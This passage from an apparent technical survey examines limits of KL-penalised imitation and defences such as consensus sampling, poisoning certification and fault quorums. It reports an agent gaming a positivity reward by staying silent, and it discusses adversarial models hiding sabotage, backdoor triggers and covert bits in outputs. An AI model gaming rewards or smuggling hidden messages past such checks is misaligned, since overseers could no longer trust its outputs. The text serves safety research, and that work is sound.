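This is the imitator's expected regret with respect to the agent when both predict the agent's actions under log loss. The imitator therefore serves as the prior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, with a penalty weight of one, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to the imitator's probability times $e^{\text{reward}}$. An output with a millionth of another's probability under the imitator needs 13.8 more units of reward to become equally likely under the best policy.

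If the developers set a limit on the total divergence, the agent can spend that allowance wherever it gains the most reward. Making something certain costs the logarithm of one over the probability that the imitator gave it:

| Total allowance | What the agent can make certain |
|---|---|
| 10 nats | An event the imitator gives one chance in 22,000 |
| 20 nats | An event the imitator gives one chance in 485 million |
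| 27.7 nats (40 bits) | An event the imitator gives one chance in a trillion |

When the imitator is a Bayesian mixture, the inequality that protects the forecaster also lets an agent behave exactly as an adversarial hypothesis predicts for its whole lifetime, with a total KL divergence from the mixture of at most $\ln(1/w_a)$, where $w_a$ is that hypothesis's prior weight. A hypothesis with a trillionth of the weight can add only about a trillionth of a nat to the mixture's prediction loss, but an agent allowed 27.7 nats of divergence can follow it completely.

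Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that such hypotheses exist for nearly optimal plans. For any score below the best the agent could expect to achieve, once an event occurs that has never happened before, some policy beats that score and diverges from the imitator by at most the penalty for the switch described in the discussion of delayed lies. This holds however safely the imitated people behaved.

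Training the imitator on more data doesn't remove the problem, because good imitation limits only the divergence of the person from the imitator, not the reverse. Suppose a person never presses a certain button, but the imitator gives pressing it a probability of 1% and the agent presses it 1% of the time. The divergence of the person from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, and the agent matches the imitator exactly. But the divergence of the agent from the person is infinite, because the agent sometimes does something the person never does.

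Cohen, Bengio and colleagues tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. The agent's lines could diverge from Mixtral's predictions by at most 10 or 20 nats in total per conversation.

An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, which usually led the student to say nothing either. The first few silences used most of the 20 nats. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the remainder. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. With a limit of 10 nats, it tried the same plan with moderate success.

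Probably fewer than one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student, so the 10-nat agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred unmodified Mixtral to the 10-nat agent in 85% of cases and to the 20-nat agent in 89%. Empty replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations, even though the limit on total divergence was the same. Developers who look at the average divergence per word could miss this, because the average falls as the conversation gets longer.

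The experiment shows that an agent can use a small allowance to switch permanently to a simple, unusual behaviour. The theorem also requires that the most rewarding plans are generally simple. The experiment doesn't show this, because silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded.

Changing the measure of distance isn't enough. Total variation distance, for example, limits how much probability the agent can move between outcomes. With a limit of 1%, the agent could still have a nearly 1% chance of causing a disaster that the trusted person would never cause.

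Cohen, Bengio and colleagues would keep the KL limit but replace the ordinary imitator with a cautious one that asks for help. As long as the true model of the person is plausible, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. An agent within 10 nats of the cautious imitator is then also within 10 nats of the person, so it can't do anything the person would never do, however much reward that would earn.

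The allowance is still cumulative, so the agent could be certain to do something that the person would do only once in 22,000 lifetimes. The agent also sometimes has to stop and ask. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues know of no practical way to compute this imitator. An ensemble of networks might approximate it, but where a catastrophe is possible, they wouldn't rely on one without a strong argument that it covers all the important hypotheses.

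### Sampling where several models agree

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, avoid posterior weights altogether. They assume that at least $s$ out of $k$ models are safe, without knowing which. The method needs to sample from each model and calculate the probability that each gives to any answer. In each round, it does the following:

1. It picks a model at random and draws an answer from it.
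2. It calculates the probability that every model gives to that answer.
3. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities divided by the average of all $k$.

After $R$ rounds without an accepted answer, it abstains. In the example below, $k$ is 3, $s$ is 2, and the third model is an adversary that always gives a sabotaged answer.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of the two lowest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
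|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.367 | 68% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.300 | 67% |
| Sabotaged | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0% |

An equal mixture would return the sabotaged answer a third of the time, but consensus sampling never does. Each round returns answer A with probability 0.25 and B with probability 0.20, so the probability that five rounds all fail to return an answer is $0.55^5$, or about 5%.

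The guarantee follows from the acceptance rule. The probability of returning a particular answer in one round is the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities the models assign to it, which can't exceed the average over any $s$ models, including the safest ones. Over $R$ rounds, the probability of an unsafe answer is therefore at most $R$ times the average risk of the safest $s$ models. If their average risk is one in a million and $R$ is 10, the method's risk is at most one in 100,000. The proof works for any definition of "unsafe", and the designer doesn't need to write one down.

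Kalai and colleagues also show that the adversaries have little control, as if they saw $R$ answers drawn from the safe models and could only choose one or none. That choice can carry at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits of hidden information, or about 3.5 bits when $R$ is 10.

Each model has the same fixed influence, so the designer's assumption about how many models are safe serves the same purpose as the prior weight. As with the truncated mean, a model gains no influence from past accuracy, and the limit applies to each question separately. The risks and the leaked information still add up over many questions. With a risk of one in 100,000 per question, the bound on the total risk reaches 10% after 10,000 questions.

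The method returns an answer only when the models' probabilities overlap. If two of three models are safe and their probabilities overlap by 0.2, the probability of abstaining after $R$ rounds is at most $0.9^R$. Reducing this bound below 1% takes 44 rounds, and the risk can then be 44 times that of the safe models. Each round also requires all the models to evaluate an answer. If the safe models are not a majority, the safety bound still holds, but adversaries may be able to force the method to abstain.

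Overlap may be tiny for long texts, because two good models can express the same content in different words. It is higher for yes-or-no questions or short factual answers. Models that are too similar are also a problem. An attacker has to plant the same hidden trigger in more than $k-s$ models to defeat the method, but Kalai and colleagues note that some prompts already bypass the safety training of many different models.

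One experiment tested consensus sampling on three image sources, one of which was adversarial and hid a 20-digit card number in its images. An equal mixture of the three would choose the adversarial source a third of the time. Across 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts when allowed one round and on none when allowed four. The two safe sources were the same image model, so their overlap was perfect, and the adversary did not try to imitate them. The experiment confirms that consensus sampling works as designed, but it doesn't show how often independently trained models would agree.

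### Newer ways to combine models

Many systems already combine language models without any such guarantee. In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) added malicious models to four kinds of multi-model system. Performance fell by an average of 7.1% on reasoning tasks and 7.9% on safety tasks. Outside supervisors that disabled or masked suspicious members restored about 95% of the original performance on average, but Yang and colleagues consider full resistance to malicious models an open problem.

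*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) changes consensus sampling so that it never abstains. If every round fails, the new method returns one of the rejected answers. This adds a term to the paper's bound, $(1-Z)^R$ times the risk of that last step, where $Z$ is the probability that a single round succeeds and $R$ is the number of rounds. The paper treats this term as negligible, but it is small only with many rounds or a lot of overlap. If $Z$ is 1% and $R$ is 10, the method reaches the last step about 90% of the time.

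The last step can also favour an adversary. It takes the $s$ rejected answers with the highest chances of acceptance and adds up the $n-s$ highest probabilities that the $n$ models assign to each, then returns the answer with the largest total. In the three-model example with two rounds, this rule returns the sabotaged answer about 26% of the time. Ordinary consensus sampling would abstain 30% of the time and never return it. The new paper reports better safety in its own experiments, but the rule as written doesn't justify giving up abstention when overlap is low.

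*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) protects against false training data. It divides a set of human preferences into 20 parts, trains a copy of a model on each, and has the copies vote on every token, the word or word fragment that comes next. Poisoned data in one part can change only one vote. If 14 copies choose one token and six choose another, an attacker has to poison at least four parts to produce a tie. The vote counts take the place of the weights, and the limit applies to each choice of token. The method requires running 20 models instead of one. Its certificate covers only tampering with the preference data. All the copies start from the same base model, so a flaw in that model can affect every vote.

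*Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026) uses a rule similar to the Bayesian guardrail, but without weights, for systems that manage computer infrastructure. Engineers list possible faults in advance. The system removes a fault from the list only when enough separate measurement sources contradict it, so one compromised sensor can't remove the true explanation. A language model may propose a change, but the system makes it only if it would be safe under every remaining fault. Otherwise, the system collects more measurements or refers the decision to someone else. The check applies to every change, however reliable the language model has been, but it doesn't protect against faults the engineers didn't list.
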